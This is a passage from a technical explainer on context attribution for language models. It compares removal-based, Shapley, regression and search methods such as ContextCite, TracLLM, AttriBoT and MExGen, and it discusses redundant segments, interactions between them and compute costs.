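The sum runs over the possible words w. For the comma, one candidate is "not", which would lower the probability of "positive" to 0.457. But BERT gives "not" a likelihood of only 0.002 in that position, so it hardly affects the average.

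On film reviews, words that people had labelled neutral scored 0.053 on average with this method and 0.175 with padding. Kim and colleagues also replaced the top-ranked words with BERT's suggestions, and the prediction fell faster when they ranked the words with their method than when they ranked them with padding.

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) found in *Double Trouble* that this second test favoured input marginalization because both the test and the method used BERT to replace words. When they deleted the top-ranked words instead, plain leave-one-out did best and input marginalization did worst. Four other tests gave no evidence that marginalization was better.

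Pham and colleagues also found a flaw in the method. In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT predicts "hot" with a probability of 0.9997 from the other words. The original sentence therefore gets almost all the weight in the average, and "hot" scores close to zero however much the classifier relies on it. The score stayed near zero even when they randomized the weights of the classifier's final layer.

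The objection also seems less serious for small removals. In Pham and colleagues' experiments, deleting one word lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 1.1 to 4.9 points, while deleting about half the words lowered it by 16 to 26 points. But average accuracy can hide changes in individual probabilities. Kim and colleagues' comma, for example, moved a probability by 0.089 without changing the label.

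Zhao and Shan applied the idea of replacing words to models that generate text. Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, score the tokens before a chosen output token as follows:

1. Give every token a random starting score.
2. Choose 30% of the tokens at random and replace them with predictions from RoBERTa.
3. Measure how far the probability of the output token falls.
4. Raise the scores of the replaced tokens and lower the others by an amount that depends on this fall. A fall of 0.40, for example, adds 0.85 to each replaced token's running score and subtracts 0.85 from every other token's.
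5. Repeat until the model still has the output token among its top three predictions after the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores have been replaced.

ReAGent needs only output probabilities. Zhao and Shan report that it matched the behaviour of six GPT and OPT models, with up to 6.7 billion parameters, more closely than seven other methods did. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) still includes it as a baseline for Llama and Mistral models. Each replacement changes many tokens at once, so ReAGent's scores aren't leave-one-out scores. Like input marginalization, it will tend to undervalue words that RoBERTa can guess. Resampling a whole sentence requires a model that can write alternative sentences, and later work applies this approach to reasoning steps.

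### Tests on models that predict the next token

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how unnatural altered film reviews were to Gemma-2b, a small language model. They counted an input as unnatural if the model assigned it a lower probability than it assigned 99% of the original sentences. They altered the tokens that an explanation had ranked highest, from 10% of the text up to half. The ranges below cover three ways of choosing the tokens.

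| Operation | Unnatural inputs, instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|
| Delete | 20–81% |
| Mask | 93–99% |
| Block attention | 63–81% |
| Replace with generated text | 1–11% |

Masking was among the worst methods here, although it was among the best for BERT. This seems to conflict with *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), which masks words in prompts to large language models on the grounds that masking introduces no such artifacts. How the model was trained also matters. For a version of Gemma-2b that Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh had fine-tuned on the task, no method made more than 2.3% of inputs unnatural.

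Basu and Chakraborty tested whether the method of removing tokens changes the conclusions. They kept the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranked highest, either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other texts, and counted how often the kept tokens preserved the prediction better than random ones. For Llama-3.2 on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the tokens chosen using attention did better than random ones in 86.4% of comparisons when the rest were deleted, but only 42.6% when the rest were replaced. For Qwen on the same task, the figures were 77.3% and 77.5%. In five of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, changing the method moved the result across their 55% threshold for positive evidence. Deletion tended to give higher figures than replacement on short texts and lower ones on long reviews.

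Both experiments altered much more of the text than leave-one-out usually does, so the problem is probably smaller when one sentence is removed from a long prompt. A reasonable precaution is to score each segment by deleting it, then rescore the few that rank highest by replacing them with filler or resampled text. If a segment's score drops sharply in the second run, the first score may have come from the gap left by deletion, or the replacement may have supplied similar content. Reading the replacements helps show which happened.

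### Measures of change

The simplest measure is whether the predicted label changes. It needs only the label, but it counts a fall in that label's probability from 0.99 to 0.51 as no change. The other measures need the model's probabilities, and they can give different sizes for the same change. The table compares two falls in probability, assuming only two possible outputs.

| Measure | 0.99 to 0.90 | 0.10 to 0.01 |
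|---|---|---|
| Label flip | No | No |
| Probability difference | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Log-probability drop | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| Log-odds drop | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| Sum of absolute differences | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| KL divergence | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The probability difference is the same for a fall from 0.99 to 0.9 as for a fall from 0.1 to 0.01. The log-probability drop depends on the ratio, so it is much larger for the second fall, which divides the probability by ten, than for the first, which divides it by only 1.1. This suits long responses, whose probabilities are very small, but it gives little weight to a fall from near certainty. Kim and colleagues use log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the output's probability. The change in log-odds is large for the first fall because the chance of a different output rises tenfold.

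These three measures rank segments in the same order for a single target output. Every removal starts from the same full-input probability, so the segment whose removal leaves the lowest probability ranks first on all three. The choice of measure matters when an analyst compares scores across different outputs, averages them, or sets a threshold.

The last two rows measure divergence, the difference between two whole sets of probabilities. Divergence can change the ranking because it also counts shifts among outputs other than the target. If a removal leaves the target at 0.40 but moves 0.30 from one alternative to another, the removal score is zero, but the sum of absolute differences is 0.60. Divergence therefore has the same drawback as discarding the sign of a removal score.

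KL divergence multiplies each original probability by the logarithm of its ratio to the new one, and adds up the products. Xu and Durrett found it unstable with a large vocabulary and used the sum of absolute differences between the probabilities instead. If a token's probability falls from 0.5 to one in a million, it adds 6.6 to the KL divergence but only 0.5 to the sum of absolute differences.

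For a response of several tokens, the analyst can add up the log-probability drops or average them. The sum gives the drop for the whole response, but small changes can add up over a long response. Averaging corrects for length but dilutes changes in single words. If a removal lowers the log-probability of only one token, by 2.0, the sum is 2.0 at any length, while the average is 0.5 in a response of four tokens and 0.05 in one of forty. Within a single response, both methods rank the segments the same way because the number of tokens is fixed.

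Neither shows where the drop occurred, so it helps to look at individual tokens. Suppose that deleting Mara's first sentence lowers the log-probability of "Mara" by 0.55 and that of "could not get in" by 0.37. More than half of the sentence's total score of 0.92 then comes from the missing name. If the locked door's score of 0.69 comes entirely from "could not get in", the door matters more to that part of the output than the keys do. Replacing the first sentence with one that still names Mara would test this directly.

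## When segments repeat or depend on one another

A segment can have a removal score near zero because the model didn't use it, or because something else supplied the same information. Leave-one-out can't distinguish these cases because it removes only one segment at a time. It also misleads when a prediction depends on two segments together, because each one gets credit for the whole effect.

### Two premises

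Suppose a model reads two premises, A and B, and the target output is "Mara will not catch a train tonight". In the strike version, A is "The drivers are on strike tonight" and B is "The station is closed tonight", and either premise alone is enough for the conclusion. In the late-shift version, A is "The last train leaves at nine" and B is "Mara works until ten", and the conclusion needs both. The probabilities are invented.

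| | Strike version: either is enough | Late-shift version: needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with A and B | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Probability with only one | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Probability with neither | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Removal score of A | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Removal score of B | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Joint score of A and B | 0.98 | 0.98 |

An analyst who looked only at the single scores in the strike version would conclude that neither premise mattered, although removing both cuts the probability from 0.80 to 0.30. In the late-shift version, each single score correctly measures the effect of removing that premise, but the scores add up to 1.96, twice the joint effect. Anyone who added them would expect a probability of 0.11 without the premises, but it is 0.30.

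Xu and Durrett's summary about the cyclist resembles the late-shift version, since the model needed two sentences of the article together.

### Sharing the credit with Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. For segments, the calculation starts from an empty input:

1. Put the segments in some order and add them one at a time.
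2. Record how much the log-probability of the target output rises when segment i arrives.
3. Repeat for every possible order and average the results for segment i.

Grouping the orders by which segments arrive before i gives the usual formula, where n is the number of segments, S is a set of segments without i, and |S| is the size of that set:

Shapley(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [log p(output | S and i) − log p(output | S)]

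Two premises can come in only two orders. In the strike version, A adds 0.97 if it comes first and 0.01 if it comes second, for an average of 0.49. In the late-shift version, A adds nothing if it comes first and 0.98 if it comes second, which also averages 0.49. B gets the same values as A.

This division is fair because the two premises play equal parts and their values add up to the joint effect of 0.98. But an analyst who sees only the two values of 0.49 can't tell whether removing one premise would leave the prediction intact or destroy it.

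Repetition also lowers a segment's rank. If four sentences state the same fact and any one of them is enough, they split their joint effect equally. With a joint effect of 0.98, each gets a score of about 0.25. A sentence that states a less important fact once, with an effect of 0.40, would rank above all four.

*TracLLM* (2025) uses Shapley values to search long inputs for the texts that led to an output, dividing groups of texts into smaller ones. It proves that the search finds the right texts if the output behaves as a unanimity game, which needs every member of some group, or an existence game, which needs at least one. These games correspond to the two versions of Mara's story, but real inputs can mix them. If the model needs a third premise together with either A or B, neither game fits, so the proof doesn't cover that case.

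### Removing several segments together

Leave-k-out tells the two versions apart when the analyst compares the joint score with the single ones:

interaction(A, B) = joint score − score(A) − score(B)

This comes to 0.96 in the strike version and −0.98 in the late-shift version. For two supporting segments, a clearly positive result means they can stand in for each other, and a clearly negative one means the model needs them together. A result near zero means their effects add up. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give an example of this, a response by Llama-3-8B about the weather in Antarctica. Two of the 98 sentences in the context were mainly responsible for the response, and removing both had an effect close to the sum of their separate effects.

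Testing combinations of segments is difficult because there are so many of them. Twenty segments form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Testing every pair can still miss a fact that appears three times, because at least one copy remains after each removal. It makes sense to start with groups of segments that have related content, such as all the sentences that give the same date. The analyst has to notice the repetition, which is harder when one sentence states a fact and two others only imply it.

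### Sufficient input subsets

Carter, Mueller and colleagues introduced a more systematic search in 2018. A sufficient input subset is a small set of segments that keeps the model's score for the target output above a chosen threshold when everything else is masked. The procedure works as follows:

1. Mask one segment at a time, always choosing the one whose loss leaves the score highest, until none remain.
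2. Restore the segments in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until the score reaches the threshold. The restored segments form one subset.
3. Set that subset aside and repeat the search on the other segments. Stop when those segments can't reach the threshold even when all of them are present.

This example adds an irrelevant sentence to Mara's two premises and sets the threshold at a probability of 0.70. In the strike version, the procedure masks the irrelevant sentence first, then one premise, then the other. Restoring the last premise brings the probability back to 0.79, so that premise forms a subset alone. The second search finds the other premise. In the late-shift version, one premise isn't enough to reach the threshold, so the procedure restores both and returns a single subset containing A and B. The output shows which kind of dependence is present, while the Shapley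 values did not.

The procedure can still miss an alternative because the subsets can't overlap. If the model needs premise C together with either A or B, the first search might return B and C. Later searches then exclude C, and A can't reach the threshold without it, so A never appears in the results.

The method also relies on the model's predictions for inputs with very few segments left, so a sufficient subset may make as little sense to a reader as Feng and colleagues' shortened questions.

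### Greedy rationalization

Vafa, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, define the best explanation of a predicted token as the smallest set of earlier tokens from which the model would still make that prediction. Finding this set is intractable for long inputs, so their method, greedy rationalization, approximates it by starting from an empty input and adding one token at a time. At each step, it tries every unused token and keeps the one that most raises the probability of the predicted token. It stops when that token becomes the model's top prediction.

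In one example, the target is "bark" and the set so far contains only "dogs". Adding "loud" gives the target a probability of 0.41, compared with 0.13 for "hungry" and 0.04 for "The", so the method adds "loud".

GPT-2, a language model from 2019, handled such fragments badly. When its only input was the word "the", at any position except the start of a text, it predicted another "the" as the most likely next word. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained it further on texts with random words missing, which didn't harm its predictions on complete texts. As with Counterfactual Training, the explanations then describe the retrained model.

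Vafa and colleagues compared the results with people's choices on 107 passages from LAMBADA, a collection of story excerpts whose last word is hard to guess without the wider passage. One person ranked each passage's words by how informative they were. A second person saw the words one at a time in that order until they guessed the last word, and the words shown by then became the human explanation. For the other methods, the researchers added tokens in order of score until the model made the right prediction.

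| Method | Average length in tokens | Shared tokens as a fraction of both sets combined | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy rationalization | 17.9 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Attention, averaged over all layers | 48.7 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Gradient norms | 60.2 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

F1 combines the share of selected tokens that people also chose with the share of human-chosen tokens that the method selected. The greedy sets were closest to the human ones, but their F1 of 0.35 is modest agreement. Attention matched people's choices better over the first five tokens, so the greedy method's advantage seems to come mainly from reaching a sufficient set with fewer extra tokens.

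In another test, each prompt mentioned a country, digressed for a sentence, and then called for the name of that country's capital. Vafa and colleagues checked every possible set for 40 of these prompts and found that the greedy sets were 1.2 times as long as the shortest ones. Every greedy set contained the country, but 57% also contained at least one word from the digression. For each of the six other methods, at least 87% of the sets contained a word from the digression.

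Greedy search may cause some of the clutter. In the late-shift version of Mara's story, adding either premise alone to an empty input leaves the probability at 0.30. If an irrelevant sentence raises it to 0.31, the search picks that sentence first and never removes it. In the strike version, the search stops after finding one premise, so its output doesn't show that the other would have worked as well.

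### Fitting a simple model to random removals

ContextCite, Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method, scores all the segments at once instead of searching for a set:

1. Choose a random subset of the segments to keep. Every subset is equally likely, so on average half of the segments go.
2. Compute the probability of the original response with that subset as the context, and convert it to log-odds.
3. Repeat, typically 32 to 256 times.
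4. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which segments were present. Each segment's weight in this model is its score.

The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalizes large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. Because only a few of the 98 sentences about Antarctica matter, 32 removals were enough for LASSO, while a regression with unrestricted weights would need more.

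A linear model gives each segment a single weight, regardless of which other segments are present. When fitted to all four combinations of Mara's premises with no penalty, it gives A and B a weight of 1.12 each in both versions. ContextCite therefore detects the repeated premises that leave-one-out misses, but like the Shapley value, it does not show which kind of dependence is present.

Liu and colleagues describe ContextCite as approximating leave-one-out scores, but the two can differ a lot when segments interact. Each premise's leave-one-out score, in log-odds, is 0.06 in the strike version and 2.23 in the late-shift version. The weight of 1.12 is an average over inputs with and without the other premise.

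The linear model's errors can reveal the dependence. For an input with only one premise, it predicts a probability of 0.69 in the strike version, where the true value is 0.79, and 0.43 in the late-shift version, where the true value is 0.30. It therefore helps to compare predicted and actual probabilities on removals left out of the fit. Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead measure whether the two agree in rank, which is less sensitive to these errors. In the strike version, for example, the linear model ranks all the combinations correctly despite its errors.

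On real data, adding up separate effects often seems to work well, though less so when facts have to be combined. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* reports that ContextCite on LLaMA3-8B has a rank correlation of 0.97 for questions about a single Wikipedia article and 0.87 for HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. The same gap appears on two Qwen models. The datasets differ in other ways, so dependence between sentences is only one possible reason for the gap.

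### Adding interactions to the fitted model

An analyst can let the fitted model include a term for the pair, where a and b are 1 if the premise is present and 0 if it isn't:

log p(output) = w₀ + w₁a + w₂b + w₃ab

In the strike version, w₁ and w₂ are each 0.97 and w₃ is −0.96, because the second premise adds almost nothing to the first. In the late-shift version, w₁ and w₂ are zero and w₃ is 0.98. The last weight, w₃, is negative when the premises repeat each other and positive when they depend on each other.

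Twenty segments give over a million possible terms, one for every subset. In 2025, Kang, Butler and colleagues introduced SPEX, which relies on nearly all of these terms being negligible. It removes segments in designed patterns and uses techniques from error-correcting codes to find the few large terms.

ProxySPEX, from the same research group, adds the assumption that when a large group of segments interacts, smaller groups within it usually do too. It fits an ensemble of decision trees to the removal results and extracts the interactions from the trees, which reduces the number of forward passes.

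Interaction terms are harder to interpret than a ranking because a reader has to know that a negative term between two supporting sentences means repetition rather than disagreement. The results also describe the model's behaviour on inputs with many segments missing, so the objection about unnatural inputs applies more strongly here than to leave-one-out.

### Scoring necessity and sufficiency together

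Pirenne, Lambrechts and colleagues (2025), in *Contributive Attribution for Question Answering via Tree-based Context Pruning*, test each candidate set R in two ways, by removing it and by keeping only it:

score(R) = α × [log p(output | input without R) − log p(output | empty input)] + (1 − α) × [log p(output | full input) − log p(output | only R)]

Lower scores are better. The first bracket measures how much support for the output remains without R, so it is near zero when R is necessary, meaning that nothing else can replace it. The second measures how much support is lost when only R remains, so it is near zero when R is sufficient. α sets the weight of each bracket.

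For premise A alone, the brackets are 0.97 and 0.01 in the strike version and 0 and 0.98 in the late-shift version. With equal weights, both versions score 0.49. The combined score hides the difference between them, so an analyst should report both brackets. For A and B together, both brackets are zero in either version, which correctly identifies the pair as the complete explanation.

Pirenne and colleagues' search method, TreeFinder, divides the input into about six chunks, scores each one, keeps the best three and divides those further until it reaches single sentences. They compared it with ContextCite and TracLLM using the model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct-1M. On HotpotQA, TreeFinder's top sentence scored worse than that of either alternative, and TreeFinder did better only when they took four or five sentences as a group. On two other datasets with longer inputs, TracLLM generally did better.

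The comparison measured quality by the combined score, which favours a method that searches for low values of that score. Pirenne and colleagues also note that the two brackets can differ tenfold in size, which makes α hard to set.

Accuracy experiments show why both tests are useful. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* includes multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, each with six supporting passages. For Qwen3-32B, keeping only the three passages that TracLLM ranked highest preserved all of the accuracy gained from the context. Removing those three lost only 44% of the gain, evidently because the other passages contained much of the same information.

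### Duplicated context and RISE

Systems that retrieve documents for a model often supply overlapping passages, and long prompts often repeat instructions. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, designed a score called RISE for such inputs. It measures how much information a segment provides about the output that the rest of the input doesn't:

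information(i) = average of [log p(output | full input) − log p(output | input without segment i)]

The average runs over possible inputs and outputs. RISE then divides each segment's value by the total so that the scores add up to 1. The expression in brackets is the ordinary removal score, so RISE has the same weakness as leave-one-out. One of Sengupta and colleagues' results is that two exact copies of a segment both get a score of zero.

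They regard this as correct, since repeating a statement adds no information. But it conflicts with the example that motivates the paper, in which two people give identical directions to a café and the first should get the credit. It also conflicts with their claim that adding redundant text leaves the scores of the original segments unchanged, because an important instruction that appears once has a positive score, and adding a copy reduces that score to zero.

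Sengupta and colleagues tested RISE on GPT-2, using questions about short passages. They duplicated, paraphrased or reordered parts of the prompts in ways that didn't change the model's answer, then compared each method's scores before and after. In the table below, "perturbation" means scoring segments by altering the input.

| Method | Rank stability (higher is better) | Overlap of the top five (higher is better) | Credit split among duplicates (lower is better) |
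|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| RISE | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Perturbation | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.73 |

RISE split credit among duplicates less than perturbation did but more than attention did. However, its rankings were far less stable, with a rank correlation of 0.31. Sengupta and colleagues say this is intentional, because RISE moves credit from repeated segments to uniquely informative ones. That may explain some of the changes after duplication, but reordering a prompt doesn't change which facts it repeats. An appendix lists RISE's stability as 0.69 to 0.74 and its split as 0.06 to 0.10 for the same three kinds of change, which is hard to reconcile with the main results.

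A second test, on 30 prompts with overlapping passages, compared how much the log-probability fell when each method's two highest-ranked segments were removed with how much it fell when its two lowest were removed. The difference was 3.79 for both RISE and leave-one-out, which removes one segment at a time, and the spread was also the same. The two methods had identical figures for splitting credit too. These matches would be expected from the formula, and they give an analyst little reason to use RISE instead of leave-one-out.

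Sengupta and colleagues also criticize perturbation because, in one prompt, it gave 92% of the credit to the question and almost none to the passages. Keeping the question in place and scoring only the passages avoids this problem without a new method.

### When the model already knows the fact

Information in the input can also duplicate what the model learned in training. Suppose the model gives the target output a probability of 0.80 with both premises and 0.79 with neither. Each premise scores about 0.01, as in the strike version, but the joint score is also 0.01. Removing more of the input won't reveal that training is the other source, because it doesn't remove what the model learned there.

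*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, from July 2026, gives the example of a passage saying that the function df.append() works in version 1 of the pandas software library. A model that learned this in training may still answer correctly after the passage is removed, so the passage scores near zero even though it supports the answer. Someone using the scores to discard irrelevant text could throw away the evidence needed to check the response.

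The paper tests this with LLaMA3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. Their training data isn't public, so the experiment creates known overlap by training each model further on a collection of cybersecurity documents. Each question has six passages, three from that collection and three from documents left out of it. The test covers ContextCite, TracLLM, Liu and colleagues' AttriBoT, and TokenShapley, which combines Shapley-style values with a search for similar stored examples.

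After the extra training, the scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM were generally lower. Agreement between the rankings before and after training ranged from 0.34 to 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top positions. Two random orderings of six passages would average about 0.33, so the lowest figures are close to chance.

The paper treats this instability as a failure, arguing that a passage that contributes to an answer still contributes when the model has also learned the fact. Whether it is a failure depends on what the score is supposed to measure. If the trained model would give the same answer without the passage, a removal score should fall. A stable score would be more useful for finding evidence, but less useful for measuring how much the answer depended on the passage. The extra training may also have altered the rankings by changing how the model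 processes passages in general.

A second experiment tested whether the scores could identify which passages came from the training collection. None of the methods were built for this, so the paper added rules that label a passage as already known when its score is low. The best result was 0.52, compared with 0.5 for guessing. This is a fairly harsh test, because the model may not have learned the relevant fact from a passage even if it was in the training collection. Still, the result shows that a low score alone is very poor evidence of prior knowledge.

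Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that if a model answers from its training, no part of the context should get credit. But under leave-one-out, a fact that appears twice in the context also gets no credit, because removing one copy leaves the other. Removing the whole context distinguishes the two cases, since the probability of the answer falls only if the model needed the context.

Prior knowledge can also be partial. If the answer's probability is 0.60 with an empty context and 0.80 with the full one, the context can account for only 0.29 in log-probability, however important its facts are to the argument. To test whether the model would follow the context over its memory, an analyst can replace the fact everywhere it appears with a false one, as Abbas and colleagues did. Changing only one copy would leave two conflicting statements in the context, and the answer would then show which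 one the model followed.

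## What it costs compared with token-level methods

Joint removals, whole-context checks and second partitions all add forward passes. How many passes an analyst can run depends mainly on model size, text length and the number of segments.

### Counting the operations

A forward pass takes roughly two arithmetic operations per token for each of the model's parameters (its learned numbers). Liu and colleagues use this rule to derive the cost of leave-one-out for N segments of T tokens each and a model with P parameters:

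1. Removing one segment leaves N − 1 segments, or T(N − 1) tokens.
2. A forward pass over those tokens takes 2PT(N − 1) operations.
3. The analyst repeats this for all N segments.

cost = 2PT × N(N − 1)

Leave-one-out takes N + 1 forward passes, but the formula includes only N because the model already processed the full input when it generated the response. The formula also leaves out the question and the response, which are usually much shorter than the context.

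If the whole text has L tokens, N equals L/T and the compute is close to 2PL²/T. Segments of 20 tokens therefore take about a twentieth as much compute as single tokens. Doubling the length of the text quadruples the compute, because it doubles both the number of passes and the length of each pass.

The table applies the formula to a 4,000-token text and a model with 70 billion parameters. The text has 20 paragraphs of 10 sentences, and each sentence has 20 tokens.

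| Analysis | Removals | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Remove each token | 4,000 | 2.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Remove each sentence | 200 | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ |
| Remove each paragraph, then each sentence of the best two | 20 + 20 | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ |
| For comparison: one pass over the full text | 0 | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ |

On hardware that sustained 10¹⁵ operations per second, the three analyses would take about 37 minutes, just under two minutes, and 12 seconds.

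Explaining several sentences of the same response takes little more compute than explaining one. Each removal pass gives a log-probability for every token of the response, so the analyst can save these and sum them separately for each sentence.

### Gradient and attention scores

Some token-level methods score every token without removing anything. A gradient method runs the model forward once and backward once to compute how fast the response's log-probability changes as each token's embedding changes, where an embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model. The backward pass takes about as much computation as another forward pass, so the total for the example is about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ operations, a hundredth of what removing each sentence takes. Attention scores take even less computation, since the model computes attention weights during an ordinary forward pass.

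A gradient measures the effect of a very small change to the input, so it can miss the effect of a large one, such as removing a segment. Suppose that weakening the word "locked" in Mara's story by 1% leaves the target output's probability at 0.80, because the model can still infer that she can't get in. The gradient for "locked" is then close to zero, even if removing the word would halve the probability.

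The scores can also lose the direction of the effect, as a removal score does when its sign is discarded. In the gradient method that Liu and colleagues tested, a segment's score is the overall size of its tokens' gradients, which is never negative. Their attention method adds up attention weights over all of the model's layers, and these weights are never negative either.

In tests, removal with the shortcuts described below generally matched exact leave-one-out scores better than gradients or attention did with similar compute. Attention did surprisingly well on Qwen 2.5 72B, scoring about 10 points higher than on Llama 3.1 70B. Attention results for one model therefore may not hold for another, and checking them requires some removals anyway. It makes sense to use gradient and attention scores to choose which segments to remove first, rather than to report them as removal scores.

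### Reusing earlier computation

Most current language models process text from left to right, so their internal results for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. Removing the 150th sentence doesn't affect the results for the first 149. Software can use key-value caching to store these results, known as keys and values, and reuse them for each removal.

Mara's story has five sentences. Without caching, five removals require the model to process 5 × 4 = 20 sentences. With caching, removing the first sentence means reprocessing the four after it, removing the second means reprocessing three, and so on, for a total of 10. For N segments, the total is:

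(N − 1) + (N − 2) + … + 0 = N(N − 1)/2

In theory, caching halves the number of operations, but Liu and colleagues measured a speed-up of about 1.6 times. They recommend always using caching because it changes the scores only by small rounding errors. Caching doesn't work for models such as BERT, which also use later words when processing earlier ones.

### Scoring paragraphs before sentences

Caching still leaves one pass for every segment. AttriBoT, Liu and colleagues' collection of shortcuts, reduces the number of passes by working from coarse segments to fine ones:

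1. Remove each paragraph in turn from the full text.
2. Keep the paragraphs with the highest removal scores and delete the others.
3. Remove each sentence in turn from the shortened text.

The method relies on a paragraph's score being close to the sum of its sentences' scores. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the two with Llama 3.1 70B on HotpotQA. This strongly supports the method on this kind of question but doesn't rule out exceptions, because only a few passages usually matter to an answer, and their large scores can dominate a correlation.

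Larger paragraphs reduce the computation in the first round but increase it in the second. In the 200-sentence example, groups of 10 sentences require 1.2 × 10¹⁶ operations when the analyst keeps two groups. Groups of 20 would take 0.9 × 10¹⁶, but groups of 40 would take 2.0 × 10¹⁶ because 80 sentences would remain for the second round. For text without paragraphs, Liu and colleagues suggest groups of about 10 sentences.

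They also suggest keeping three to five paragraphs when only a small part of the text is relevant to the question. Keeping five instead of two raises the compute in the example to 1.8 × 10¹⁶, which is still less than a sixth of the compute needed to remove every sentence from the full text.

Deleting the other paragraphs changes what the second round measures. Suppose the drivers' strike and the station closure in the strike version of Mara's story are in different paragraphs, and only the strike's paragraph is kept, because it contains another important fact. The strike scored 0.01 in the full text because the closure could replace it, but it scores 0.97 in the shortened text because nothing can.

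An analyst can avoid this by leaving the low-scoring paragraphs in place during the second round. The example then takes 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, about twice as many as with the shortened text but a fifth as many as removing each of the 200 sentences in turn. The resulting scores are ordinary leave-one-out scores.

### Refining only the important segments

Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, introduced a method called MExGen that keeps the whole text in this way. It can move from paragraphs to sentences, phrases and words, but it divides a segment further only if the segment passes two tests. The segment must be among the k highest-scoring ones, and its score must reach a threshold after the following rescaling, which gives the lowest score a value of −1 and the highest a value of 1:

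rescaled score = 2 × (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score) − 1

The five sentences of Mara's story have removal scores of 0.92, 0.01, 0.25, 0 and 0.69, which become 1, −0.98, −0.46, −1 and 0.50 when rescaled to the range −1 to 1. With k set to 3 and a threshold of 0, MExGen would divide the sentences about the keys and the locked door. The sentence about the brother ranks third but falls below the threshold, so it stays whole.

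In a text of 20 sentences with 20 words each, scoring every word takes 400 removals. Scoring every sentence, and then the individual words in only two of them, takes 60 removals (20 sentences and 40 words). This gives scores for single words where the detail matters and for whole sentences elsewhere.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested MExGen on news summaries, splitting sentences into phrases, and on questions about short passages, splitting sentences into words. They compared leave-one-out with two more elaborate ways of scoring segments. One, C-LIME, fits a linear model to inputs with a few segments missing, and the researchers suggest using 5 or 10 such inputs per segment. They judged each ranking by removing the highest-ranked text first, up to 20% of the tokens, and measuring how much the output changed.

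Leave-one-out was never more than 2.5 points behind the better of the two elaborate methods, on scores that ranged from about 13 to 63. It also beat PartitionSHAP, which divides the text into spans of tokens, in seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset. For Llama-3-8B on the questions, leave-one-out scored 54.9 and PartitionSHAP 38.5. PartitionSHAP could use at least as many model runs as the two elaborate methods needed, so its lower scores weren't due to having fewer runs. The tests don't isolate how much MExGen gains from refinement, since the methods also differ in where they cut the text.

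Asking the model to rank the segments itself needs only one more response, but the resulting rankings never beat leave-one-out in these tests. DeepSeek-V3's ranking matched leave-one-out at 13.5 on one set of news articles, but scored 10.5 on another, where leave-one-out scored 12.3. The gap was much larger for the smaller Granite-3.3-8B, whose ranking scored 9.5 on the second set, while leave-one-out with log-probabilities scored 18.9.

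When a service returns only text, without log-probabilities, MExGen has the model write a new response after each removal and measures how similar it is to the original. This is slower than scoring the existing response, and it changes the ranking. In two of their tests, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found correlations of only 0.43 to 0.58 between rankings based on log-probability and those based on text similarity or related measures. They recommend using log-probabilities when they are available.

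### What a coarse search can miss

Repetition across paragraphs causes the most serious failure. If the strike is in paragraph 2 and the station closure is in paragraph 9, both paragraphs score close to zero, because removing either one leaves the other to support the prediction. A search that keeps only high-scoring paragraphs then discards both, and the second round can't recover them.

Opposite effects can also cancel out within a paragraph, as they can across a whole context. The search then discards the paragraph, even if it contains the strongest evidence on each side.

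A paragraph can also rank low because its evidence is concentrated in one sentence. Five sentences that each score 0.20 give their paragraph a score of 1.00, ahead of a paragraph with a single sentence at 0.90. An analyst who keeps only the top-ranked paragraph then loses the highest-scoring sentence.

One extra forward pass, with all the discarded paragraphs removed at once, helps detect the first problem. If the log-probability falls sharply, the search has missed something. The same pass also detects evidence lost to a cutoff that was too strict. It doesn't detect opposite effects, because those still cancel out, so it's worth scoring the sentences of a few discarded paragraphs as well.

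### Searching long inputs

*TracLLM* applies a similar search to contexts of thousands of words, but scores groups with Shapley values to reduce the problem of repetition. The analyst chooses K, the number of texts to find, and the search works as follows:

1. Divide the context in half repeatedly until there are more than K groups.
2. Score the groups and keep the best K.
3. Divide each of these in half and score the new groups.
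4. Repeat until each of the K groups contains one text.

With 200 texts and K set to 5, the search starts by scoring eight groups of 25. It then scores at most 10 groups in each of the five remaining rounds, so it scores no more than 58 in total. The context also gets shorter each round as the search discards groups.

Estimating Shapley values requires adding the groups in several random orders. With five orders, the search takes about 290 passes, compared with about 1,000 to estimate a Shapley value for each of the 200 texts directly. The number of passes grows with K and the logarithm of the number of texts, so the saving is largest for long contexts with few relevant texts. The guarantee described earlier applies only if K is at least as large as the number of texts responsible for the output.

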